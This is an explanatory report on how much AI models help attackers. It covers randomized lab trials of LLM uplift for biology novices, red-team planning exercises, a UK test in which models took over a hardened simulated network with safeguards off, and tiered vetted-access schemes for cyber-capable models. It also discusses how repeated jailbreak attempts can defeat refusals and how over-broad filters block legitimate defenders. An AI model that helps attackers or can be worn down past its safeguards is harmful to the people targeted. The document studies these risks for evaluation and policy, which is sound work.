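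Most developers have done none of this. Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models* found documented safeguards in 1.4% of biological models other than large language models. Chan and colleagues cite a survey in which 61.5% of the biological tools rated as potentially dangerous were fully open-source, and in which a tool's potential for misuse did not correlate with its accessibility. Carter and Butchello would reserve fully open release for tools with very little potential for misuse, since a developer can't take back a model that others have copied. They also ask funders to help pay for hosting the rest, because a university laboratory can post weights online once and do nothing further, while an API needs somebody to run it for years.

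## Trials of whether AI models help beginners with laboratory biology

The studies of poisons and redesigned proteins tested software on its own, so they couldn't show how much better a person would do with it. Measuring that requires a trial with human participants. Several teams have run such trials with large language models (LLMs), the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Most tested beginners, because a lack of laboratory skill has probably stopped many people who might otherwise have tried to make a biological weapon, and anyone can ask an LLM to explain a laboratory procedure.

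### How to measure uplift in a laboratory

Uplift is the difference between what a user achieves with a product and without it. Researchers can't test the same beginner both ways, because the first attempt teaches skills that carry over to the second. They therefore randomly assign people to two groups, one with LLMs and the internet and the other with the internet alone. The second group keeps the internet because anyone planning harm already has a search engine. Random assignment means the groups can differ in talent or determination only by chance, and statisticians can calculate how large a difference chance is likely to produce.

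Researchers can't ask volunteers to make a weapon, so the trial needs a stand-in task. Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) argue in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* that the task must above all be safe, even when a beginner gets it badly wrong. It should also resemble something an attacker would have to do, and few people should be able to do it without AI. If most of the group with internet access but no AI succeeds, the AI group has little room to do better.

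In a pilot trial, ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico, none with laboratory experience, tried a routine procedure with bacteria. The researchers judged the task too easy. Three of the five people who had OpenAI's o1 model finished on their first attempt, compared with one of the five who had only the internet. If o1 made no difference, a gap at least this large in its favour would still occur by chance about a quarter of the time, so the pilot is more useful for designing later trials than for judging o1.

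Researchers also have to choose their measure of success in advance. If they try 20 unrelated measures and accept any result that luck would produce less than 5% of the time, an AI that has no effect still has a 64% chance of appearing to help on at least one. Researchers can guard against this by publicly registering their main measure before the trial begins. They can also hide from the graders which group each sample came from.

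### Active Site's trial

The largest public trial of this kind took all these precautions. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes how the non-profit Active Site brought 153 beginners to a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, for eight weeks in summer 2025. Most were undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. They could attend 39 four-hour sessions.

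The draw gave 77 people access to the leading LLMs of the time from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the filters against misuse switched off. The other 76 could use the internet, but with LLMs blocked. Before the draw, everyone took a four-hour lesson in using LLMs so that the groups would start equally familiar with them.

The participants attempted five tasks that together resemble the work of building a virus from its genetic sequence. The team chose low-risk materials that did not combine into anything dangerous. The three core tasks were keeping human cells alive, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a virus that cannot reproduce by itself. Staff gave participants a goal for each task but no instructions. Participants had to work out a method and pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones.

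The main measure was the proportion of people who completed all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with LLMs did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without them (6.6%).

So few people succeeded that two more successes in the LLM group would have put it ahead. The success rate with LLMs was 0.79 times the rate without them, with a 95% interval of 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore consistent with LLMs cutting the success rate by about three-quarters, making no difference, or more than doubling it.

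The difference between the two rates was −1.4 percentage points, with an interval from −9.9 to 6.9. When the team planned the trial, it assumed that 18.8% would succeed without LLMs and 40.4% with them, a gain of 21.6 points and slightly more than a doubling. The result excludes a gain of 21.6 points but not a doubling, so the claim that the trial "ruled out a large effect" depends on whether the effect is measured as a difference or a ratio.

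The low success rates also made it harder for the trial to detect an effect. The team calculated that it had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would have raised the success rate from 6.6% to about 12%. By the usual formula, a trial would need about 250 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of the rate itself, from 6.6% to 13.2%. Neither Active Site's task, which was too hard, nor the Los Alamos task, which was too easy, could show uplift clearly.

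### Results for the separate tasks

The separate tasks give a somewhat better picture because more people completed some of them.

| Task | With LLMs | Internet only | Ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring out tiny volumes of liquid | 82% | 78% | 1.05 (0.89–1.25) |
| Keeping human cells alive | 69% | 55% | 1.25 (0.97–1.62) |
| Assembling DNA | 16% | 18% | 0.85 (0.42–1.69) |
| Producing the virus | 18% | 12% | 1.54 (0.72–3.29) |
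| Measuring the amount of RNA in a sample | 10% | 7% | 1.58 (0.57–4.43) |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% | 0.79 (0.24–2.62) |

The LLM group did better on four of the five tasks, though every interval includes 1, the value for no effect. The percentages imply that 14 people with LLMs produced the virus, but only four of them also assembled the DNA. Nine people without LLMs produced the virus, and five of them also assembled the DNA. The main result depends on these small overlaps, so it could easily have been reversed.

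The best evidence that LLMs helped comes from the cell task, which the LLM group completed about six days sooner on average. Among people who attended at least 35 sessions, 80% succeeded with LLMs and 62.5% without, a gap that chance alone would rarely produce. But this comparison excludes dropouts, who may have differed between the groups, and it is one of many the team made.

The team also combined all five tasks in a single statistical model. They estimated that LLMs multiply the chance of success on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62, and that the probability that LLMs help at all is about 85%. The researchers decided on this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than a measure chosen in advance. They also broke the tasks into 22 steps and found the LLM group ahead on 21. Those 21 results are far from independent,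 because anyone who reaches the fifth step of a task has also passed the first four, so they are weaker evidence than 21 separate results would be.

I conclude from these figures only that there is probably a modest benefit, and Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* draws much the same conclusion.

 The data suggest with some confidence that the effect was not very large, and they leave its exact size open.

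### What forecasters had expected

Before the results came out, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 77 people to predict them. Parry, Williams and colleagues report in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* that the median forecast was 12% success without LLMs and 27% with them. Superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions, came closest, at 8% and 16%. The 17 virologists were furthest off, at 30% and 40%.

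The virologists' main mistake was to overestimate how many beginners would succeed without AI. They thought nearly a third would, and they expected LLMs to add about 10 points, less than the 15 points implied by the overall medians. People who have worked in laboratories for years may forget how hard the work was to learn. The virologists were a small group, though, and the differences between groups of forecasters could be partly luck.

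The institute also asked for the probability that people would, by accident or on purpose, cause a disease outbreak in 2028 with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. Among the 65 people who answered again after learning the results, the median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Twenty-six lowered their estimate, 30 did not change it and nine raised it. A small change seems right because the trial could not exclude a doubling.

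The forecasters said they would react more strongly to a clear effect. If a repeat of the trial found 25% success with LLMs and 5% without, their median estimate of the outbreak risk would be 0.7%. They did not expect such a result soon. Their median forecasts for the LLM group's success rate were 7% in a 2026 repeat and 11% in a 2030 repeat. They may have overcorrected after overestimating the results of the first trial.

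### A much larger effect at the computer

Beginners gained far more from LLMs when they only had to work at a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) describes a study by Scale AI, a company that supplies data to AI developers, and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation. The researchers gave 57 beginners problems from eight sets, ranging from multiple-choice questions to design tasks that allowed up to 13 hours.

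The researchers report that beginners with LLMs were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, with a 95% interval from 2.63 to 6.87. The interval is for a ratio of odds, where the odds are correct answers divided by wrong ones. Accuracy itself more than tripled, from about 5% to over 17%. The interval is far from 1, so luck is a very poor explanation for the difference.

The study was less strict than Active Site's. The team randomly assigned the 47 participants with technical backgrounds, but the other ten alternated between working with and without LLMs, which has the advantage of comparing each person with themselves. Some participants also had experience testing language models, which most beginners lack.

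On a test of practical virology questions, beginners scored 0.28 with LLMs and 0.05 without, while experts without LLMs scored 0.22. Beginners with LLMs beat the experts on three of the four tests that allowed the comparison. But the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question, while the beginners had ample time, so these scores don't show that an LLM gives a beginner the skill of a virologist.

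LLMs alone often scored higher than beginners using them. On a molecular biology test, LLMs alone scored 0.49 and beginners using them scored 0.25. Many participants evidently rejected correct answers or asked the wrong questions. The reverse was true on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, where beginners with LLMs scored 0.28 and the best model alone scored 0.21. Still, the results suggest that uplift could rise as people learn to use existing models, even if the models don't improve.

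LLMs made no clear difference on one long virology task, where the internet group scored 0.58 and the LLM group 0.53. The researchers had given both groups the scientific paper explaining the underlying method, and they suspect this removed the hardest part, finding the paper. The result is shaky because the team also accidentally left out part of the instructions for this task, but it illustrates that an LLM adds less for someone who already has the right document.

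### Why knowing and doing come apart

Chan and colleagues warn against directly comparing uplift figures from such different tasks, and 4.16 and Active Site's 0.79 are also on different scales. The two figures therefore don't show that LLMs are five times as useful for desk work as for laboratory work. Expressed as an odds ratio, Active Site's result for keeping cells alive is about 1.8. This is still well below 4.16, and there are several likely reasons for the gap.

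A laboratory procedure fails if any step fails. Suppose a procedure has five steps that depend on knowledge and five that depend on manual skill, and a beginner has a 75% chance of getting each one right. The chance of finishing is 0.75^10, or about 6%. If an LLM raises the chance on each knowledge step to 95% and does nothing for the others, the chance of finishing rises to about 18%.

| | Without the LLM | With the LLM |
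|---|---|---|
| All five knowledge steps right | 24% | 77% |
| All ten steps right | 6% | 18% |

Scores on a written test of the knowledge steps would rise by 53 points, but only 12 more people in every hundred would finish the procedure. Even perfect knowledge could not raise the success rate above 24%. But the ratio is about the same in both rows, so multiplication alone cannot explain why the laboratory ratios were so much lower.

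The rest of the gap probably comes from advice that beginners could not use or check. In Active Site's DNA task, the LLM group asked for materials sooner than the internet group but did not get the right ones any faster, because the models often suggested wrong sequences and supplies. Hong and colleagues think beginners may not know enough to recognise such mistakes or ask a good follow-up question. During preparations for the Los Alamos pilot, volunteers received instructions from a version of ChatGPT that could handle video to press red buttons that the machines did not have.

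Some manual skills are also hard to learn from text. Both groups in Active Site's trial named YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single LLM. Forty per cent of the LLM group never uploaded a picture, although a photograph of struggling cells might have got them better advice. Yet people who used LLMs more, or uploaded more pictures, were not clearly more successful on the cell task. Over the eight weeks, the internet group grew more convinced that LLMs would have helped them, while the LLM group grew less convinced that LLMs helped.

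Chan and colleagues cite an analysis which argues that people overstate how strong a barrier hands-on skill is. The analysis also found that current models can accurately guide a user through recreating a dangerous virus. This finding is evidence about the quality of the guidance, but it does not show how many beginners could follow it.

### Whether beginners are the right people to test

The strongest criticism of these trials is that they tested beginners, while some of the best-known biological and chemical attackers had scientific training. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which released nerve gas on the Tokyo subway in 1995, recruited science graduates, and American investigators blamed a senior army biodefence researcher for the anthrax letters of 2001. A trained person may need help with only one or two problems, can ask precise questions, and can spot a bad answer. AI models may therefore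 raise an expert's chance of success by a smaller proportion than a beginner's but by more percentage points, and an expert who succeeds may do more harm.

Experts are also likely to benefit from a new model before beginners do. If developers wait to act until beginners succeed in a trial, experts may already have had the same help for a year or more.

The best reply is that beginners far outnumber experts. Suppose one person in a million would try to kill on a large scale if they could, and that the rate is the same for beginners and experts. A country of 300 million people would have 300 beginners who would try, but its 200,000 biology PhDs would include an average of 0.2 experts who would. If a model raised an expert's chance of success by 15 percentage points, the expected number of extra attacks would be 0.2 × 0.15 = 0.03. The model would add as many expected attacks by raising each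 of the 300 beginners' chances by 0.01 percentage points, or one in 10,000.

These figures are invented, and they assume, perhaps wrongly, that experts are no more likely than others to want such a thing. But they show that even a tiny uplift for beginners could matter, and no trial with 77 people in a group could detect an uplift of one in 10,000. Active Site's trial therefore can't show whether beginners or experts deserve more concern, so both need testing.

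Experts are harder to test than beginners. In a post for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, one of the people behind Active Site's trial explains that experts are difficult to recruit and that success at new research is difficult to define. Research closer to real weapons also needs stricter supervision. Experts differ greatly from one another, so randomly assigning a small number of them could easily produce unequal groups. Researchers could avoid this by giving each expert two tasks of similar difficulty, one with an LLM and one without, in random order, and comparing that expert's two results. They would need to show that the tasks were equally hard. There seems to be no public laboratory trial of this kind.

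### Tests of 2026 models

Participants in Active Site's trial mostly used models such as OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. Developers have since replaced these with much more capable models, so the trial's results do not describe current ones. Nobody seems to have published a comparable laboratory trial with 2026 models. The newer evidence comes from developers and testing organisations and consists mainly of small studies of planning and design.

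Anthropic ran several trials for Claude Mythos 5 in 2026. In one, seven chemists with PhDs had access to the model and three had only the internet. The group with the model did significantly better, and its members judged that the model had made up for expertise they lacked. In another, five teams of three planned a hypothetical biological attack using the model. Each team had a biologist, someone with operational experience and a skilled LLM user. The teams reported moderate to high uplift at most stages, but every plan still had critical gaps.

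A third exercise had a beneficial goal, protecting a crop from an imaginary engineered disease. Six biologists each worked with an LLM expert for 16 hours. Two of the three teams without a specialist in plant disease outperformed all three teams with one. If specialist knowledge made no difference, a result at least this strong would still occur by chance one time in five. Graders estimated that the work would have taken between 40 and 95 working days without AI, but no team worked without it to test that estimate.

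Anthropic repeated the crop exercise with Mythos 5.1, this time with two specialist teams and three generalist ones. The specialists scored slightly higher, but the graders could not reliably tell which teams were specialists. Together, the exercises suggest that the model makes up for much of the specialist knowledge a biologist lacks, at least for work done on paper.

Experts who tried to plan attacks with Mythos 5.1 also rated its uplift on a scale from 0, no better than a simple web search, to 4, comparable to a world-leading expert. None of them gave it a 4. The biologists' median rating was 2, which means the model saved an expert meaningful time. Two chemists rated it close to a knowledgeable specialist, while a third gave it 0. Anthropic reported that people who knew how to challenge the model's advice caught its errors more often, while others carried them forward. This supports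 the view that experts get more out of the same model, and matches what happened to the beginners in Active Site's DNA task.

Models have also kept improving on written tests. Mythos 5.1 scored 0.58 on the virology test on which experts averaged about 0.22. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* reports that an OpenAI model outperformed every model SecureBio had previously tested on three of four knowledge tests. SecureBio also had the model carry out longer tasks, such as writing code for a laboratory robot. Such a robot could do some of the manual work that held beginners back in 2025, but a beginner would need access to one.

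We can't tell from any of this how many beginners would now complete Active Site's core tasks. The number is probably higher than in 2025, since the models make fewer mistakes and people have had more practice with them, but only another trial could measure the increase.

### What a developer can decide before the trial is done

The results of a trial like Active Site's will always lag behind the newest models. According to METR's post, the trial took four people more than a year of work and cost $1.9 million, and four new leading models came out while it was running. A developer usually has days or a few weeks between finishing a model and planning its release.

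The post proposes large trials about twice a year, with quick tests of every new model in between. The trials would show how well the quick tests predict what people can do. If a new model scored about the same on the quick tests as one that had given beginners little help in a trial, its developer would have some grounds for releasing it on similar terms. If it scored much higher, the old trial would offer little reassurance.

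This works only if the developer can tighten the model's filters after a trial with worrying results, which it can't do once people have downloaded the model. Even a reversible release may be too risky if a few months of misuse could cause a catastrophe.

Good filters take months to develop, so developers can also build safeguards before they know whether they need them. The post recommends deciding in advance which trial results would require stronger safeguards. A developer might choose a gain of 15 percentage points, which a trial of Active Site's size would probably detect. Choosing the number beforehand makes it harder to explain away an inconvenient result.

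The main developers already take precautions without being certain that their models help beginners. Anthropic says it is difficult to tell whether Mythos 5 could significantly help people with basic technical training make a known type of weapon, so it treats the model as if it could. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) similarly places the GPT-5.6 models in the company's "High" category for biological and chemical risk and describes matching safeguards. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* goes further and states that Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5, could give a malicious user "capabilities they could not find anywhere else".

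Filters that block dangerous questions also block honest biologists. Anthropic admits that it made Fable 5's filters broad so that it could launch sooner, and planned to make them more precise afterwards. Starting with broad filters makes sense because a company cannot take back help it has already given to an attacker. Anthropic also offers vetted researchers fuller access.

Under this approach, a developer can impose restrictions without a trial but needs good evidence to relax them. A result like Active Site's would not be enough, because the trial found no clear benefit from LLMs but could not rule out that they more than doubled a beginner's chance of success.

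## AI models with hacking skills: different access for different users

In Active Site's trial, beginners could get advice from an AI model but still had to do the laboratory work by hand. By contrast, a model that can run programs can carry out a computer attack itself, so even an unskilled user who gets it to do so may gain nearly all of its hacking ability.

The best public evidence of how much that is comes from the UK AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), which reports that two OpenAI models took over a simulated company network called Zero Energy in every completed run.

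### The Zero Energy test

The institute spent five months building Zero Energy with SpecterOps, a security firm. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design. Unlike earlier test networks, Zero Energy had no deliberately planted weak route for models to find. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that the models received a single objective, administrative control of the research systems, and no guidance on how to reach it. The results below come from *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026).

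| Model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | – | – |

The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all twelve attempts, but it may still fail sometimes, since a model with a 78% success rate would do equally well about one time in 20.

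Several conditions favoured the models. OpenAI's safeguards against misuse were off. The network had automatic protection, but no person or AI was watching for intruders. One of Windows' defences was off because it worked badly in the simulation, and the software lacked recent updates. A mistake in the network's setup also let the models reach protected systems without first breaking into the outer ones. However, the institute thinks the models could do better with a bigger budget or a human steering them.

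The institute did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker. Someone who could never break into such a network alone would gain a chance of success close to the model's own success rate. A professional might succeed without the model and would mainly save time and money by using it.

AI models' hacking ability has grown quickly. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete a test involving a 32-step attack on a weakly defended network. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts. The AI Security Institute estimates that the attack would take people about 20 hours. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, a report by the testing company Irregular, gives GPT-6 Astra a 39% success rate on challenges rated hard, compared with 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but neither model solved any challenge in the top difficulty category.

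### Why repair and attack start with the same discovery

Anyone who knows about a flaw in a program can repair it or use it to break in. Someone who wanted to find poisons with the drug company's software at least had to change a sign in the scoring formula, but an attacker looking for flaws makes the same request as a defender and wants the same answer.

The next steps that attackers and defenders take are also hard to tell apart. A defender with a thousand suspected flaws has to find out which are real, and the surest way to test one is often to write a program that uses it to break in. Attackers want the same kind of program, called an *exploit*. Companies also hire specialists, called penetration testers, to attack their networks. The only difference between a tester and a criminal may be a contract that the model has no access to.

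The main argument for graded access is that a filter based only on requests must either block many honest users or help some attackers.

### Anthropic's three tiers

Anthropic first gave access to its Mythos Preview model only to selected organizations, through Project Glasswing. The project began in April 2026 with about 50 participants, including Microsoft, Nvidia and Google, which used the model to find flaws in important software. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) describes the June expansion to power, water, healthcare and communications companies.

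At the time of that expansion, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* said that a general release would need much stronger safeguards, and that as far as the company knew, no developer had built them yet. It was difficult to make them both strong and precise. The following week, Anthropic released the same underlying model under two names. Fable 5 had safeguards and was available to anyone, while Mythos 5 was available only to vetted users.

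Anthropic has since dealt with the lack of precision mainly by blocking broadly and exempting people it has checked. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) says the safeguards on its general models "block most cyber work". Ordinary users can still look for flaws in their own source code and repair known problems. Professionals whose work is blocked can apply for one of three tiers of access, which *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes in detail.

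| Tier | Who may apply | What Anthropic checks | What it unlocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense | Organisations and individuals who do security work, including maintainers of free software | Identity, a description of the work, basic account security | Responding to break-ins, analysing malicious software, confirming flaws |
| Red Team | Organisations only, up to 75 users | The above, plus a record of security testing, staff background checks and stronger account security | Penetration testing with permission, developing exploits |
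| Specialized | Organisations only, up to 25 users | The above, plus permission to test critical systems and a need that the Red Team tier doesn't meet, in a review with the US government | Testing power grids, flight systems and transfers between banks |

All three tiers include Mythos models. The tiers differ in what the safeguards allow, so a hospital's security team may use the same model as a firm testing the power grid but get more refusals. Extortion, mass destruction of data and election interference are forbidden in every tier. Anthropic also records what members do, with some exceptions, to look for misuse.

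An earlier version of the page, from October, gives reasons for turning organisations away. Anthropic is more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers, because such organisations are more likely to pass the hacking ability on or use it for something else. Clearview, by contrast, treated police work as a sufficient reason to sell.

### OpenAI's Daybreak tiers

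OpenAI used similar levels before renaming them. Its *Trusted Access for Cyber* describes an ordinary version of GPT-5.5, the same model with more precise safeguards for verified defenders, and a special version for authorised attacks. *Expanding Daybreak as the cyber defense window narrows* describes the two tiers that OpenAI introduced within its Daybreak programme in August 2026.

Daybreak Blue is for most defenders and unlocks general models for finding flaws, analysing malicious software and checking repairs. Daybreak Red provides models OpenAI has trained specifically for security work, including GPT-5.6-Cyber, and lets users develop and test exploits. Both tiers are open to approved individuals as well as organisations, so a lone researcher can apply to use OpenAI's models for work that Anthropic reserves for organisations.

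Individual applicants must be at least 18. OpenAI considers their identity, intended use and ability to improve security more widely, and requires them to strengthen their account security. *Access Restricted to Vetted Partners* adds that members of both tiers accept continuous monitoring and a legally binding agreement.

The difference between the tiers can be very large. TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model* gives OpenAI's figures for the share of a set of security requests that each version completed.

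| Version | Requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, ordinary access | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, the earlier special model | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

Blue made hardly any difference here, but the requests seem to have come from the more dangerous end of security work, which Blue isn't meant for. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) says Blue removes the separate filters around GPT-5.6 Sol, so most of these refusals seem to come from the model's training.

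OpenAI treated its next model, GPT-6 Astra, more strictly. *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026) rates Astra "Critical" for hacking ability, a first for an OpenAI model. The rating means that, with suitable tools, Astra can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. OpenAI planned to release Astra with safeguards and to open its advanced security functions to a small group of testers, then to Daybreak Blue.

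In OpenAI's tests of attempts to trick the model into helping with attacks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. If an attacker made ten such attempts on Astra, each with an independent 8.5% chance of working, the chance of at least one success would be about 59%. Real attempts aren't independent, and OpenAI has other filters and stricter rules for suspicious accounts. Still, a safeguard that usually works can fail against someone who keeps trying, so the company also needs to detect repeated attempts.

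### A small firm asks for the highest tier

Suppose a nine-person firm tests the networks of small electricity companies and applies to Anthropic for Specialized Access.

An organization's business registration number, legal address and company email, together with the applicant's photo identification, help establish who it is. Anthropic prefers evidence that it can check independently, such as a public register, and says a screenshot usually isn't enough. A small testing firm without an industry accreditation must have existed for at least a year to get even Red Team Access. This rule makes a front company slower and more expensive to set up, but a criminal could still register one and wait a year.

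The firm's purpose is harder to establish. It can show public information about its services, professional certificates for at least two testers, and a recent contract, test report or client reference. The certificates mostly prove skill, which a criminal may also have. A reference from an electricity company is much better evidence, since someone with authority over the systems can confirm that the firm had permission. For the highest tier, the firm must also show that it is allowed to test critical systems and explain what it can't do with Red Team Access. All this evidence describes past work and present plans, so it doesn't guarantee that every later request will serve a client.

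The remaining evidence concerns whether somebody could steal or borrow the account. The firm must use login methods that a fake website can't capture, devices it controls, limits on outgoing network traffic, a single company login system and malware protection. Background checks address the risk that an employee with a login misuses it. The firm declares that it has these controls. Anthropic's software enforces some of them by keeping access inactive until certain settings are correct, but it can't easily confirm a background check.

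The firm would probably get Red Team Access at best. Anthropic says most infrastructure organisations doing defensive work don't need the highest tier, and it gives applicants any lower tier they qualify for while it reviews the rest. Approval would cover only the firm's own systems. To use the model for clients, the firm would need separate approval for each service, and it could give clients only finished work that its staff had checked. Because the firm's business is testing other people's networks, approval for client work matters at least as much as approval for its own systems.

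### The US government's bar on foreign nationals

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that led to voluntary tests of advanced models' hacking abilities (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*). Ten days later the US Commerce Department went much further, using export controls to bar Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5, according to Kahn (2026), *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*.

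The ban covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The Express Tribune's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US order limiting foreign access* (2026) reports that the company received no specific details of the security concern. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that Anthropic disagreed with the order but shut off both models for all customers to ensure it complied. Anthropic had released Fable only that week.

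On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore access to Mythos 5 for a small group of defenders and infrastructure providers. The same day OpenAI announced that, at the administration's request, it was limiting GPT-5.6 Sol to customers the administration had approved. AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026) reports that there were about 20 of these customers, whom OpenAI did not name. OpenAI accepted this as a temporary step but said such a process should not become "the long-term default".

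Fable stayed offline even though Mythos, the version with fewer restrictions, had returned. This makes more sense if the government was worried about who could use the models, and not only about what they could do, because Mythos went to a short list of known organisations while anyone could sign up for Fable.

Foreign governments attack American networks and can force people or companies under their control to help, which is the case for considering nationality. Anthropic similarly considers whether somebody could compel an applicant to hand over access. But that risk depends mainly on where an organisation operates and who has power over it, so a French engineer working for Anthropic in California is in a very different position from a contractor for a hostile army.

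Nationality is a poor filter, even if foreigners are riskier on average. For example, suppose a model has a million users.

| Users | Number | Attackers | Risk per user |
|---|---|---|---|
| American | 600,000 | 50 | 1 in 12,000 |
| Foreign | 400,000 | 200 | 1 in 2,000 |

In this example, a foreign user is six times as likely as an American to be an attacker. Barring foreign users would stop at most 200 attackers, along with 399,800 harmless people, and would leave all 50 American attackers with access. Some of the 200 would get back in through an American's account or a front company. The skilled state attackers the rule is meant to stop are probably the best at doing this.

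A citizenship rule can also exclude useful defenders, such as staff at NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency. Both organizations had joined Glasswing, according to a *Financial Times* report cited by SiliconANGLE. Yet the rule would have cleared Harold Martin, the American contractor who took secret material home from the NSA.

A filter also has to be practical. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a briefing by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, says companies must now consider whether they need controls on their users' nationality. Most online services ask for an email address and a payment card but not a passport. Anthropic shut out Americans too, which suggests that separating users at short notice would have been hard.

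A list of approved customers is better in principle because officials can look at each organisation's work and security. But in June, nobody outside the process could tell which evidence counted, and a rejected company had no published standard to meet. Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress, complained that appointees were choosing "company by company" without a law or oversight. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, said almost nobody in his industry saw a factual basis for the action against Anthropic. This is only his account of his colleagues' views, but the government could have answered it by publishing its reasons.

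By October Anthropic was again offering a general model, Fable 5.1. The government still helps review applicants for Specialized Access, who must now also meet the company's written requirements.

### What vetting costs

Safeguards also cause refusals and delays for honest users. Axios found that many defenders were facing high refusal rates across the leading models. OpenAI warned that Astra's safeguards could stop legitimate work, including tasks with no obvious connection to security. Vetting reduces these problems for users who pass it, but Anthropic's *Real time cyber safeguards on Claude* says the company expects to reject some eligible applicants by mistake and to block some legitimate work by approved users.

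Suppose 1,000 firms apply, of which ten are fronts for criminals, and the reviewers reject eight of the fronts and 5% of the honest firms. About 50 honest firms lose access to keep out eight dishonest ones. These rejections do more good than harm only if a front would do, on average, more than about six times as much harm as an honest firm would prevent. That is probably true for the ability to attack a power grid but probably not for analysing a malicious email attachment, which is a good reason to make the lower tiers easy to enter. Anthropic aims to answer Defense applications in two days and Red Team applications in two weeks, although Red Team applications are taking longer because of high demand.

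Large firms have several advantages. Many already have the certificates, accreditations and compliance staff needed for the higher tiers, and early Glasswing members move into the Specialized tier without a new review for current models. OpenAI has let companies such as Accenture, IBM, CrowdStrike and Cisco build its models into the products and services they sell. A small competitor without approval has to explain to clients why it can't offer similar products, and may have trouble winning the contracts that would help it get approved.

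The developers have tried to limit this effect. Anthropic accepts other evidence from small testing firms, and individuals can get Defense Access on an ordinary paid plan. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* describes $35 million in credits that organisations securing free software can share. These measures make the tools cheaper, but an independent researcher who develops exploits still can't join Anthropic's Red Team tier as an individual.

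Vetting also makes approved accounts worth stealing or selling. In OpenAI's test, the completion rate for requests was 1.5% with an ordinary account and 95% with a Red one. A criminal would clearly pay more for the Red account, although completing a request isn't the same as breaking into a company. Secure logins protect against thieves but do much less against a member who rents out access, since that member can pass every login check. Limiting the number of users and reviewing unusual activity are more useful in that case, provided somebody acts on the findings.

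### Whether defenders gained time

Project Glasswing was supposed to let defenders repair important software before attackers had models of similar ability. Reuters' *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* (2026) reports that partners found at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July. Anthropic's own scans of free software found another 5,500 by October. More than 33,000 of the total have so far been rated high or critical severity. Anthropic says the partners' true total is probably much larger, because it surveyed only some of them.

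These figures are counts of flaws discovered. A flaw remains dangerous until someone repairs it and users install the repair, as the victims of WannaCry learned. Suppose a program has 100 flaws and the defenders' model finds 60 of them. If attackers later get the same model, it will probably find mostly the same 60.

| Repairs made before attackers get the model | Flaws it still finds for them |
|---|---|
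| None | 60 |
| 10 | 50 |
| 45 | 15 |

A head start thus helps only to the extent that people repair flaws during it. It helps less if the attackers use a different model. If their model finds a random 60% of the remaining flaws, it will still find 33 of the 55 left after 45 repairs.

The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 soon reached a similar level to Anthropic's Claude Mythos in the UK institute's tests. The institute thought hacking skills were increasingly a by-product of general improvements in models' ability to program and work independently, so a developer may produce them without trying to. But GPT-5.5 had safeguards for ordinary users, so attackers did not automatically gain all the abilities it showed in tests.

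There is also little direct evidence of how much faster defenders now repair flaws. In weekly sessions, British government staff used leading models to search public government code for flaws. In *When AI Leaves the Lab* (2026), their account of the sessions, DSIT and NCSC caution that a high test score doesn't necessarily mean a model will help find and fix real flaws. In October Anthropic (2026) acknowledged that Glasswing had not yet reduced the risk enough. Finding flaws had become easier than ever, but defenders still had the slower work of checking and repairing them.

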